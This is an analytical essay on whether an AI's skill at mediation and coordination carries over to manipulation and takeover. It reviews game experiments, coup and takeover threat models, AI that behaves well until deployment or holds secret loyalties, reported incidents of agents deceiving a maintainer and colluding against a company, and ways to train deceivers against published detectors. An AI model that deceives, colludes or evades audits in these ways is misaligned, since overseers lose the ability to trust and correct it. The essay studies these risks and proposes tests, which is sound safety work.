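The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind and concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning techniques reliably help. The difference between cooperating and coordinating is clearest in a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Neither can gain by abandoning the other, and people who play repeatedly usually alternate between the two concerts. In a study by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. When the researchers asked, it could predict that the other player would alternate, but it did not act on the prediction. It coordinated better when they had it predict the other player's move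 before choosing.

The first half of the conclusion fits newer models poorly. It rests mostly on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which were at least as cooperative as people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of Li and Shirado's reasoning models were not, and Payne's models refused to make even token concessions. How readily a model cooperates seems to depend on its training and on how the prompt describes the situation.

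The finding about coordination holds up better, although it may no longer apply to the strongest models. In Rocca and colleagues' matching game, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always settled on the expected word, as long as at least one player knew both professions. But the gap between predicting and acting appeared again in Payne's games. In one, Gemini 3 Flash noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, then predicted another threat just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

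Newer evidence also supports doubts that larger models or more reasoning reliably help, with exceptions. Against the most sophisticated opponent in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the largest Qwen2.5 model lost more points per match than the smallest (13.0 versus 4.9 as the seeker), and telling models to reason harder did not consistently help. Having GPT-5.4 write down its forecast and best reply before choosing raised its score by 9 points a match as the hider, but made no clear difference as the seeker. In Slater and colleagues' simulated rooms, however, GPT-5 was much better than smaller models at planting beliefs.

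If social skill rose with general ability, as in the common-cause reading of the shared-skills argument, these results should be more regular. They also count against the expectation, which Dafoe attributes to Christiano and Shulman, that AI systems will learn to cooperate without special investment. A developer who wants a model that coordinates well may have to train it to predict what its partners will do and act on those predictions. Predicting its partner's moves helped GPT-4 take turns, and a bargainer would first need the same kind of prediction to tell which partners will give way.

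## What a takeover would require

An AI that can tell which partners will give in has an advantage in bargaining, but that is much less than lasting control over society. The second premise of the shared-skills argument is that takeover requires the same three abilities as mediation: modelling minds, planning around reactions and persuading. Whether this is true depends on how the takeover happens.

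*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists his six abilities that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and making money. Only manipulation is mainly about people, though strategy also involves predicting them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a longer list that adds computing power, automated factories, secrecy, and the ability of many copies of one system to work together. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. But he stressed that a power-seeking AI may well fail to gain power, because people and other AI systems will resist.

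The table sorts these abilities into five routes, which a real attempt would probably combine.

| Route | Modelling minds | Planning around reactions | Persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting people | Useful for choosing whom to approach | Essential for keeping followers in step | Central, unless money or threats will do |
| Receiving authority | Essential for knowing what overseers look for | Essential for avoiding suspicion | Modest, since good work may be enough |
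| Hacking | Slight, except where a person guards the way in | Essential against active defenders | Slight |
| Military or economic force | Slight once machines replace soldiers and workers | Essential against rivals | Depends on how many people must cooperate |
| Automated research | Slight | Slight, until others notice the results | Slight |

### Routes that depend on people

Carlsmith names four ways an AI could get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. An AI with enough money could hire people without changing their opinions. Persuasion matters more when the job is dangerous or illegal and the recruits have to trust each other, as in a coup.

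Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, which discourages opposition. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, and each will go along with a coup only if he expects at least 60 of the others to do the same. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, none of them does. If each hears a false report, from a source he trusts, that 70 others have already agreed, they all go along.

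In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. Officers plotting a coup hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already happened. This is the mediator's method from the joint bid, where private advice worked because each firm did best by following it. The adviser hardly needs to be eloquent, because the forces already trust it. An honest adviser in the same position could stop a coup by truthfully telling each commander that the others were loyal. On this route the second premise looks right, since the skill of bringing people to a common expectation serves both purposes.

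An AI could also receive authority without recruiting anyone. Carlsmith expects developers to deploy systems that are useful and behave well in tests, and some systems may behave well only because that gets them deployed. Such a system has to understand what a few testers are looking for and hide what it would do later. Mediation gives practice at the first but not the second. The AI may not need to persuade people much either. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president, without needing to be persuaded, replaces officials with AI systems that put his orders first, over the objections of the press and officials who resign.

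### Routes that avoid people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. Forethought's central argument is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. If machines did the fighting and the administration, a leader could have a workforce loyal only to him, and a developer could make the AI secretly loyal to himself. Partial automation might be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI.

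The study describes four ways of seizing power with military AI. The systems might be designed to obey one commander, they might have a secret loyalty, someone might hack them, or someone might secretly build a private force. None of these requires persuading soldiers. All four assume AI far more capable than today's, and three assume that armies have already given it control of their weapons. Persuasion could still matter earlier, for example to convince a legislature to buy the systems. Forethought also gives persuasion a larger role in democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power.

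Hacking and research depend even less on social skill. Carlsmith points out that an AI skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. That supports the safety researchers who prefer an AI that is brilliant at science and clumsy with people. But he adds that a specialist can be very dangerous too, such as one that designs a new virus. Bostrom notes that an AI skilled enough at AI research might give itself the social skills its developers had left out.

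Wealth gives its owner power only while other people honour the owner's claim to it, so an AI that got rich would still have to anticipate how much people would put up with. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become that dominant.

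Planning around reactions therefore matters on almost every route to takeover, at least once opponents can respond. Persuasion is essential only where an AI needs people it can't pay, force or replace. The second premise is too strong if it means that every takeover requires all three abilities. It is closer to true in the near future, while people still do most of the work that keeps a ruler in power, and less so as machines do more of that work.

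In July 2026, an AI agent in a security test used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The same month, some 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* by Cotra (2026), who helped investigate. The attack on Hugging Face was more successful, and it relied on agents cooperating, which Carlsmith had listed as a possible advantage of AI systems over human groups.

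### Whether modest persuasion could be enough

An online essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, defends the opposite view, that an AI only slightly better than people at persuasion could take over. A friend of the essayist had objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new tricks and push back, so no one can talk their way to the top for long. The essay gives Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as counterexamples. It argues that an AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also start with the people who run an AI company, whose products reach almost a billion users.

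Scale can make up for a lack of skill. If an AI talked to a billion people and only one in 100,000 became willing to act for it, it would have 10,000 helpers. It would not need to understand the rest, because the willing ones would identify themselves. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that o3 persuaded cooperative people without first learning what they thought. If the essay is right, limiting how many people one system can reach would do more to prevent this than limiting a mediator's understanding of other minds, which would do little.

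The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. The essay admits that most people with such ambitions fail, and the ones who succeeded are weak evidence about the odds. Backing many candidates improves the odds only if the failures don't expose the sponsor, and any failed candidate could reveal who backed them. The experiments on AI persuasion also measure something less demanding than recruitment, because a movement needs people to stay loyal when loyalty requires sacrifice. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded expert debaters, but most of the effect had gone ten months later.

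The essay's better evidence is that some users have already damaged their own lives out of devotion to a chatbot. A commenter adds that an AI might matter more as a way to connect people than as a mastermind. Five people with different skills who would not otherwise trust each other could work together because they all trust the AI. Mediators help people cooperate in the same way, and this help would be useful to both volunteers and plotters.

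Another commenter asked what an AI that could persuade but couldn't run factories would do with its power. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and then take over. On that account, the AI could begin a takeover through persuasion but would need robots to complete it.

### Why a takeover needs a lead

Persuasive skill helps a takeover only if others can't match or resist it. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has one of his six "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Carlsmith says that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's own ability, and that the opposition will have AI too. Forethought says that if everyone had the abilities that help with a coup, different groups could keep one another in check, but it worries that a few executives or officials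 will get those abilities first.

A settlement requires no such lead. Alder and Birch could share £300,000 in saved legal costs without either firm being cleverer than the other, because both would avoid a trial. Dafoe and colleagues use this difference to support their hypothesis that widely spread gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also expect cooperative skill to spread, because each party benefits from helping its partners improve.

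In a hypothetical example, two parties divide a joint gain of 100 points in proportion to their coercive skill. How the split changes depends on which party's skill improves.

| What changes | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and their skills are equal | 50 | 50 |
| Both double their coercive skill | 50 | 50 |
| Better cooperation raises the joint gain to 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Only A doubles its coercive skill | 67 | 33 |
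| Only A doubles its coercive skill, and the joint gain rises to 120 | 80 | 40 |

In the last row, cooperation has improved, but B is still worse off than at the start. The joint gain would have to reach 150 for B to get its 50 points back. Better cooperation therefore increases the total, but B is protected only if its own skill keeps pace.

Dafoe and colleagues say that the cancelling argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been careful with one another. Deterrence assumes that each side can find and hurt the other. Carlsmith notes that a hostile AI might have no "return address" and could keep copies of itself, so a threat to retaliate might do little to deter it.

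The paper also uses history to suggest that large cooperative groups tend to beat small parasitic ones, since cells combined into larger organisms, and tribes into cities and states. But those groups often grew by conquest, and the paper itself says that rivalry between groups probably drove the process. People outside a group may lose when it cooperates better, as in a coup, where the plotters first have to solve a cooperation problem among themselves.

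### One AI and many people

The hypothesis is weakest when one AI deals with a large number of people whose own skill doesn't change. Suppose A is an AI that deals separately with a million people, each in B's position. When A doubles its coercive skill, each person drops from 50 points to 33, and A gains almost 17 million points. These gains don't cancel out, and A had to learn the skill only once. Practice doesn't seem to solve this, since the debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached for eight hours still lost to the AI when it wrote at its normal speed and length.

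People have defences that the example leaves out, such as comparing notes, warning others, passing laws and no longer using the system. All of these depend on someone noticing the manipulation, which is often hard. A person who accepts a slightly worse deal than she could have had, as Alder did, sees nothing to report.

Another answer is to give each person an AI adviser as capable as the AI they face. That would restore the balance in the table if the advisers are independent. If one company supplies both the mediator and everybody's advisers, the balance isn't real, as it wasn't for the officers who all trusted one system. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that AI developers share powerful abilities with several independent groups. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* hoped that AI would spread power more evenly by making everyone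 persuasive. Someone replied that a few owners of very expensive machinery might use it to rise far above everybody else. Who is right depends mostly on who gets access and when.

### Trust that a usurper can fake

A mediator needs the parties to tell it their real limits, believe that it isn't working for the other side, and accept a settlement they are free to refuse. Someone with an army of loyal robots needs none of this to take over, but a usurper without an army needs some of it for a time. In Bostrom's account, an AI pretends to be nice while it covertly prepares to take over. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after deployment, until the balance of risks changes.

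A usurper therefore has to win trust that it doesn't deserve. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that someone can put up as collateral, which deters ordinary cheating. Suppose an AI mediator earns £1 million a year in fees, and would lose a year's fees if it were caught cheating Alder. Even if it could keep the whole £190,000 that its lies took from Alder, cheating would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 19%. An AI that expects to be in control after a takeover won't need customers, so the collateral is worth nothing to it. A long record of fair settlements is good evidence that a mediator won't cheat on the next one, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with a chance at lasting power.

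Most usurpers don't need visible neutrality. An AI that openly serves one president doesn't have to look impartial, and Kydd's model shows that even a mediator is sometimes more believable when it is partial. A usurper does need to look neutral when its power comes from standing between people, like the AI that slowly made Alder and Birch unable to deal with each other directly. It can look neutral by splitting every settlement evenly for as long as that suits it. It would find it much harder to let both firms inspect its instructions, its training and its dealings with the other side.

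So getting better at winning trust may help a usurper, but getting better at submitting to checks mostly doesn't. This difference depends on how well the checks work. Forethought warns that secret loyalties may be very hard to detect, particularly if the auditors' AI is weaker than the system they are examining. It recommends giving auditors access to a model's internals and training data as well as its answers.

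## Testing whether a coordination skill grows without a harmful one

Auditors who can examine a model's training can also measure how that training changed its abilities. These measurements could test the third premise of the shared-skills argument, that ability gained in mediation carries over to manipulation. If it always carries over in the same proportion, nobody can build a better mediator without building a better manipulator. If the proportion depends on the training method, developers can choose methods that improve mediation and add little ability to manipulate.

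### Differential progress as a measurement

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed this kind of measurement for AI safety research in general. A method can raise a safety score merely by making a model better at everything, and they called this unintended general gain a "capabilities externality". They advised researchers to measure the safety gain and the general gain separately and report how the two compare. For example, image classifiers that label pictures more accurately also tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar ones, but some methods improve flagging with little effect on accuracy.

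For a mediator, the unintended gain to watch is manipulation. Measuring it would put a number on the differential progress that Clifton and Martin called for at the 2022 seminar. A test would have four steps:

1. Score a model on mediating and on deceiving.
2. Train one copy to mediate, and give a control copy the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as chemistry.
3. Score both copies again, on disputes that neither has seen.
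4. In every deception test, make a real effort to draw the ability out. Tell the model to deceive, try many prompts, and if necessary train it briefly to lie.

The last step is there because a model that can deceive but declines to would otherwise look harmless.

In this invented example, two training programmes, A and B, start from the same model. Each score is the percentage of test disputes in which the model succeeds.

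| Programme | Mediation score | Deception score | Useful gain | Harmful gain | Harmful gain per point of useful gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 55 | 40 to 52 | 15 | 12 | 0.8 |
| B | 40 to 50 | 40 to 42 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

A produces the better mediator, but it adds four times as much deception as B for each point of mediation skill. If B's ratio held, developers could get A's 15 points of mediation skill with 3 points of deception instead of 12.

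The control copy shows how much of this comes from mediation training itself. Suppose the control's chemistry training raised both scores by 2 points. Subtracting those points leaves A with a ratio of 10 divided by 13, or about 0.77, and B with a ratio of zero. A would then be evidence that mediation skill transfers to deception. If the tests were sound, B would be a counterexample to the claim that every gain in coordination skill is also a gain in manipulation.

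### What the ratio can hide

A ratio doesn't show how close a model is to a threshold. Suppose Alder's lawyers catch the lies of any model that scores below 50 on deception and miss them above that. If the ratios stay constant, programme A reaches 50 when its mediation score is only 52.5, and programme B gets there after five rounds, with a mediation score of 90. B is clearly the better choice, but it only delays reaching the threshold. If the original model had scored 49 on deception, a single round of B would have taken it across. Developers therefore need to know the level of the harmful ability as well as how fast it is growing.

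The second problem is hidden ability. Suppose programme B's testers only asked the model to deceive, and another team then spends an afternoon training both the original model and B's mediator to lie. The original now scores 44 on deception and the mediator 54. The harmful gain is 10 points for 10 points of mediation, a ratio of 1.0, so programme B had taught the model both to deceive and to hold back. The original model needs the same training because otherwise the team couldn't tell whether the afternoon had revealed the mediator's ability or created it.

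Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends that governments encourage certain AI abilities, including helping people find trades and agreements, because a country gains from them even when its rivals have them too. But it warns that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. Costello and colleagues did something similar when they trained away GPT-4o's safeguards for their study of conspiracy theories. A low deception score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that testers tried as hard to make the model deceive as a determined misuser would.

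The third problem is that the two tests use different scales. A deception test of 100 tasks might have 40 so easy that every model passes and 55 so hard that none does, leaving only five that can show any change. A rise from 40 to 42 looks tiny but means that the model has mastered two of those five. Uneven difficulty like this can reverse the comparison between A and B. A change of units does no harm, because doubling all the deception scores would still leave A's ratio four times as high as B's.

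Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Beyond the high score*. If a system scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another, we can't conclude that it is better at the second without knowing how hard each domain is. They applied a possible remedy to a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which software agents must deal with unfamiliar others. Twenty-three teams entered, and the final round used 51 scenarios that the agents had not met before. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it demanded, then used the labels and each entry's scores to estimate how much of each ability the entry had.

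The resulting profiles did not always match the rankings. Some low-scoring entries were better at cooperating than entries above them, and the top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds. This weakness could make a training programme look safer than it is. If a model raises its "coordination" score by exploiting the test, the measured gain overstates the real one, and dividing the gain in the harmful skill by it gives a ratio that is too low.

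The profiles cover only prosocial abilities, although Melting Pot also includes scenarios that involve deception and competition. Adding deception to the profiles would let researchers measure both a coordination skill and a harmful one on scales that account for difficulty. But the contest compared finished entries, so it can't show whether training one ability improves another.

### What hidden-role games teach

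In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a secret minority tries to avoid discovery while the majority talks and votes to find it. The majority practises pooling information and acting together, while the minority practises deceit. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three such games and kept three others for testing. The model first imitated the moves of winning players, then improved through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The main reward depended on whether its side won. It played against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, throughout.

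The table shows how often the trained model won across all six games, against Gemma and against a model that it had never faced.

| Side that the trained model played | Opponent | Wins after imitation | Wins after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma, the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden minority | Gemma, the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
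| Hidden minority | Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

If winning as the majority counts as the useful gain and winning as the hidden side as the harmful one, the ratio of harmful to useful gain is about 1.35 against Gemma and zero against the new opponent. The model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular, whereas its teamwork worked against both opponents. But the ratio of zero applies only to the reinforcement stage. Imitating winners had already raised the hidden side's win rate against the new opponent from 26.7% to 37.5%, about as much as it raised the majority's. The results also come from one family of small models, and the gains on unfamiliar games varied between training runs.

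He and colleagues then tested the model outside the games with AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62% of conversations, compared with 47% after imitation and 31% after the longest reinforcement training. But partial lies, such as concealing or equivocating, rose from 27% to 45% over the reinforcement stage. In total, the model misled users in 74% of conversations before that stage and 76% after it, and the share of truthful answers did not clearly change.

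In the games, too, the hidden players told fewer outright lies but more often accused people they knew to be innocent, and the record of play could not disprove these accusations. A developer who counted only outright lies would have concluded that the training made the model more honest, when the model had moved towards the kind of deception that Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction also failed to remove.

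AI-LieDar measures a model's propensity to deceive, because it records what the model does when it has a reason to lie. The study did not push the trained model to lie as well as it could, so it does not show how training affected the model's ability to deceive users.

The study offers some evidence on how far social skill transfers. In a wider tournament of 17 games, the trained models improved mainly at hidden-role games. Two of the three model sizes tested also improved at bargaining, but the models did not clearly improve at bluffing games. Other work that He and colleagues describe suggests that skills transfer better between similar tasks. Wenyue Hua and colleagues trained models in six kinds of negotiation and coordination, and found that practice in one kind helped most with others of similar structure. Sarangi and Salam found that training small models on theory-of-mind puzzles helped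 with similar puzzles but not with ones built differently.

Mediation and manipulation can work in very similar ways. The AI that brokered a fair deal for Alder and the AI that cheated it both held private conversations, looked for hidden limits and chose what to pass on. If skills transfer more between tasks that resemble each other, practice at live mediation is more likely to improve manipulation than practice at drafting group statements, which is the Habermas Machine's task.

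Testing the third premise requires training a model to mediate and then trying hard to get it to manipulate. Neither Tešić and colleagues nor He and colleagues did this. Until someone does, the premise rests on analogy with games in which deceit was part of the training.

### Why competition teaches both skills

Hidden-role games may be an unfair test of the premise, since they reward deception directly. But competition is hard to avoid when teaching cooperation well. Though Dafoe and colleagues suspected that rivalry builds coercive skill along with cooperation, they point out that rivals improve as the learner does, so the challenge grows gradually and keeps the learner motivated. Without rivals, a designer would have to keep inventing harder exercises.

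In a variation of He and colleagues' experiment, a single model controlled both teams and learned only by competing against itself. After 40 rounds of updates, its win rate against Gemma on the training games had risen from 56.7% to 68.6%, although it had never played Gemma in training. Around round 90, its output degenerated into rambling. The version that did best in the long run learned one seat at a time, with unchanging teammates and a fixed opponent.

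Dafoe and colleagues ask whether developers could separate the cooperative gains from the coercive ones afterwards. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the balance between the two also depends on how long training continues. Between rounds 180 and 240, the majority side's win rate against Gemma rose from 61.1% to 66.4%, while the hidden side's fell from 74.4% to 63.9%, mostly because of losses in unfamiliar games. In one of those games, spies sabotaged missions less reliably than before. This was a side effect of overtraining, and the model became clumsier in other ways, so it is hardly a safety method. But it shows that cooperative and coercive gains need not move together, even within one training run.

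A cleaner approach is to reward particular skills instead of victory. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding only wins gave unstable results, so they separately trained reading (working out who held which secret role) and influence (such as steering other players' votes). Reading improved more steadily. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying players' allegiances rose from about 55% to about 78%. On an influence task, drawing votes away from a hidden werewolf, gains ranged from 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model.

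Developers can reward a model for reading people without rewarding it for persuading them. Researchers could measure whether practising one skill also improves the other by training a separate model on each and testing it on the skill it wasn't trained on.

### Detecting deception

Detecting deception is the best candidate for a social skill that protects people without helping others cheat them. Alder would not have accepted £630,000 if it had recognised that the ceiling was invented.

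In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, as a detector on dialogue from the game Avalon, in which two of five players are secretly evil and sabotage the group's missions. Language models wrote most of the dialogue (5,000 remarks from 250 games), following 37 tactics that ranged from sharing evidence to half-truths and reverse accusations. A fifth of the remarks came from an honest investigator, with notes on what each player might believe and what strong suspects wanted the investigator to believe.

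On 25 new games, the best detector named exactly the two evil players in 18, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16. Random guessing would succeed in one game out of six. A small model can therefore match a leading one at detection, which suggests that a model can develop this skill before it has a leading model's general ability.

The advantage shrank with real people. On 20 games that humans had played, the same detector's round-by-round accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.58 on a measure that rewards catching evil players and penalises false accusations. But it named exactly the right pair at the end in only 35% of games, and some of the other trained versions did no better than the untrained model. Saad and colleagues note that artificial dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human lying, and they have not tested their detector outside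 Avalon. Avalon gives a detector a public record of failed missions to reason from, whereas Alder had only what the AI said.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used the game Among Us to compare how well language models deceive with how well they detect deception. In the game, a few impostors must kill their crewmates without being exposed, while the crew must finish its tasks or vote the impostors out (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Each model received one rating as a deceiver and another as a detector. Models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving. If that pattern holds, ordinary progress favours the deceiver, and protection will require deliberate investment in detection.

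*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in the game Mafia. A detector program was worse at identifying the mafia players in 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o than in 28 games played by people. GPT-4o may be better at lying, or people may leave more of the clues the program looks for.

Another method doesn't rely on inferring what someone is thinking from conversation. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also showed that deception can be detected in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This kind of detector seems to offer more one-sided protection, because an auditor can use it on an AI mediator but the mediator can't use it on Alder's finance director.

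### Whether a detector can train deceivers

Anyone with a copy of a detector can use it to train a model to deceive without being detected. They would have the model write misleading messages, run the detector on them, reward the messages it doesn't flag, and repeat this thousands of times. Saad and colleagues argue that their investigator's notes do not teach deception, because none takes an evil player's point of view. They accept that a model could learn to imitate the labelled deceptive remarks. But training against the detector would require only its output, not the notes or the remarks.

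An experiment by He and colleagues came close to this test. Their hidden players practised against Gemma, which tried to unmask them, and learned to beat it without doing any better against a different opponent. If that result is typical, deceivers who trained against a published detector would mostly learn to evade that detector, and defenders could respond by using several and keeping some of them private. This protection may not last, because He and colleagues suggest that training against varied opponents could produce deceptive strategies that transfer to new ones.

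Detection can also help an attacker directly. In Avalon's full rules, one good player, Merlin, secretly knows who the evil players are, and the evil side can still win at the end if its Assassin identifies Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model in one fixed role at a time, the Assassin was the only one of four roles to show clear, sustained improvement. It learned to say little during discussion and concentrate on working out who Merlin was. In the pump dispute, an AI working secretly for Birch could use the same skill to notice which person at Alder had begun to doubt it, or tell when Alder was bluffing about its minimum price.

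Detecting deception therefore protects people mainly when the person at risk has the detector. Alder can use it to discover that the ceiling is false, but a partisan mediator can use the same detector to find Alder's real limit.

It is unknown how much training a model to detect deception also makes it better at deceiving. Saad and colleagues measured only whether their model caught evil players. Avalon would make this easy to test, because the same model could play an evil role before and after it learns to be the investigator.

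## Coordination tools that do not depend on modelling minds

Training an AI to detect lies might also make it better at lying. People can avoid that risk wherever they can coordinate without a mediator who has to model their minds. For example, an auctioneer can sell a crane to whoever values it most without using any of the three skills in the first premise of the shared-skills argument.

Coordination tools differ in how much they have to work out about people. An auction needs one number from each bidder. A program that checks whether a firm has kept a promise needs the firm's records, not its directors' motives, and a contract needs a court or some other means of enforcement. An AI that negotiates for a client needs far more, because it has to understand what the client wants and estimate what the other side will accept. Improving a tool that has less to work out about people should teach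 us less about manipulation, but all these tools can do harm in other ways.

### Rules that turn numbers into agreements

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Birch values a used crane at £10,000 and a rival values it at £5,000. If both bid honestly, Birch gets the crane for £5,000. Birch's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding less than £10,000 could only lose it the crane at a price it would have accepted, and bidding more could only win it the crane for more than £10,000. Birch doesn't have to guess what its rival thinks, and the auctioneer doesn't have to understand either bidder.

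An auctioneer can still cheat. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe a seller who sees bids of 5 and 10 and charges the winner 9, as if the loser had bid that much. Birch could not detect such a fake bid. It serves the same purpose as the false £630,000 ceiling in the pump dispute but takes less skill, because Birch has already written down the most it will pay. Bidders can cheat too. If Birch pays its rival £1,000 to stay away, the price falls to zero unless the seller has set a minimum.

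Blind bidding is a similar procedure for settling claims over money. Suppose a claimant would accept as little as £60,000 and an insurer would pay up to £80,000, and neither knows the other's limit. Each types in a figure that the other side never sees. If the insurer's offer is at least as high as the claimant's demand, the software settles the case halfway between them, which is £70,000 if both entered their true limits. If the offer is lower than the demand, each side learns only that the case didn't settle, so making a generous offer does little to weaken a side's position in later talks.

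| Claimant's demand | Insurer's offer | Settlement | Claimant's gain | Insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £80,000 | £70,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £70,000 | £80,000 | £75,000 | £15,000 | £5,000 |
| £70,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £75,000 | £65,000 | None | £0 | £0 |

Overstating its floor by £10,000 earns the claimant an extra £5,000. If the insurer lowers its offer by the same amount, the settlement returns to the original figure, and if both go further, they lose a deal worth £20,000 to them together. A claimant that knows about this risk still has reason to overstate. Suppose it expects the insurer to offer honestly, with every figure between £60,000 and £100,000 equally likely. An honest demand always produces a settlement and gains the claimant £10,000 on average. Its best demand is about £73,300, which gains it about £13,300 on average but loses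 a third of the deals that would have benefited both sides.

Blind bidding has nevertheless settled many cases. Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes the version run by Cybersettle, a New York company. The insurer enters three offers and the claimant's lawyer three demands, and the software compares them round by round until an offer exceeds a demand. PropertyCasualty360's *Cybersettle launches new settlement system* (2007) reports that the company had handled over 160,000 transactions and more than $1 billion in settlements. Infolaw's *Smart settlement* reports that similar software helped settle an English small claim over unpaid course fees in 2019, after more than three months of offers and a telephone mediation had failed. None of this shows how many worthwhile deals the bidding missed.

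Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, studied missed deals in an experiment with 160 people. In half the sessions, the software also settled near misses. If raising the defendant's offer by 30% would have met the demand, it split the difference. Many real services used this rule. In the experiment, defendants responded by offering less, and the settlement rate was 63.5% with the rule and 65.4% without it. The rule lowered the rate from 76.5% to 69.2% when the two sides' limits usually overlapped a lot, and raised it from 54.3% to 57.8% when disputes were harder.

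The experiment also shows that a rule can produce honesty without persuading anyone. When the figures crossed, the claimant's demand set the price. Without the tolerance rule, the defendant's offer therefore affected only whether a deal happened, and defendants offered within about 6% of their true limits, while claimants asked for 32% or 73% more than their floors, depending on the type of dispute.

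Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can avoid this problem entirely. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best rule always secures at least half of the possible gain from trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest AI bargainers left some gains unrealised.

### Sharing things and counting opinions

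Blind bidding handles only one number. Adjusted winner, a procedure by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, divides several items between two parties. Suppose Alder and Birch are closing a joint workshop, and each distributes 100 points among the items they own together.

| Item | Alder's points | Birch's points |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 50 | 30 |
| Patent | 30 | 20 |
| Vans | 20 | 50 |

1. Each item goes to the firm that gave it more points. Alder gets the workshop and the patent, worth 80 points to it, and Birch gets the vans, worth 50.
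2. Alder is ahead, so it gives something back, starting with the item on which the two firms' points are closest in proportion. That is the patent.
3. Alder hands over shares of the patent until the firms have equal points. At 60% of the patent, each has 62.

Both firms do better than the 50 points they would get by splitting everything equally. If both were honest, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other division could make one firm better off without hurting the other. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, mention a finding that the procedure would have produced an agreement very close to the one Carter brokered between Egypt and Israel. That comparison may make the procedure look better than it is, because analysts chose the points knowing how the talks had ended.

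A firm that knows the other's points can exploit them. If Alder claimed 32 for the workshop, 22 for the patent and 46 for the vans, just above Birch on the two items it wants, it would get about 77 of its true points and Birch about 52. The software needs no model of either firm, but a firm that wants to cheat needs either a model of the other or a leak of its points. An honest firm still always gets at least half the total by its own valuation. Aziz and colleagues proved that, with a suitable rule for breaking ties, the procedure delivers at least three-quarters of the best possible total even when both sides have settled on their best false reports.

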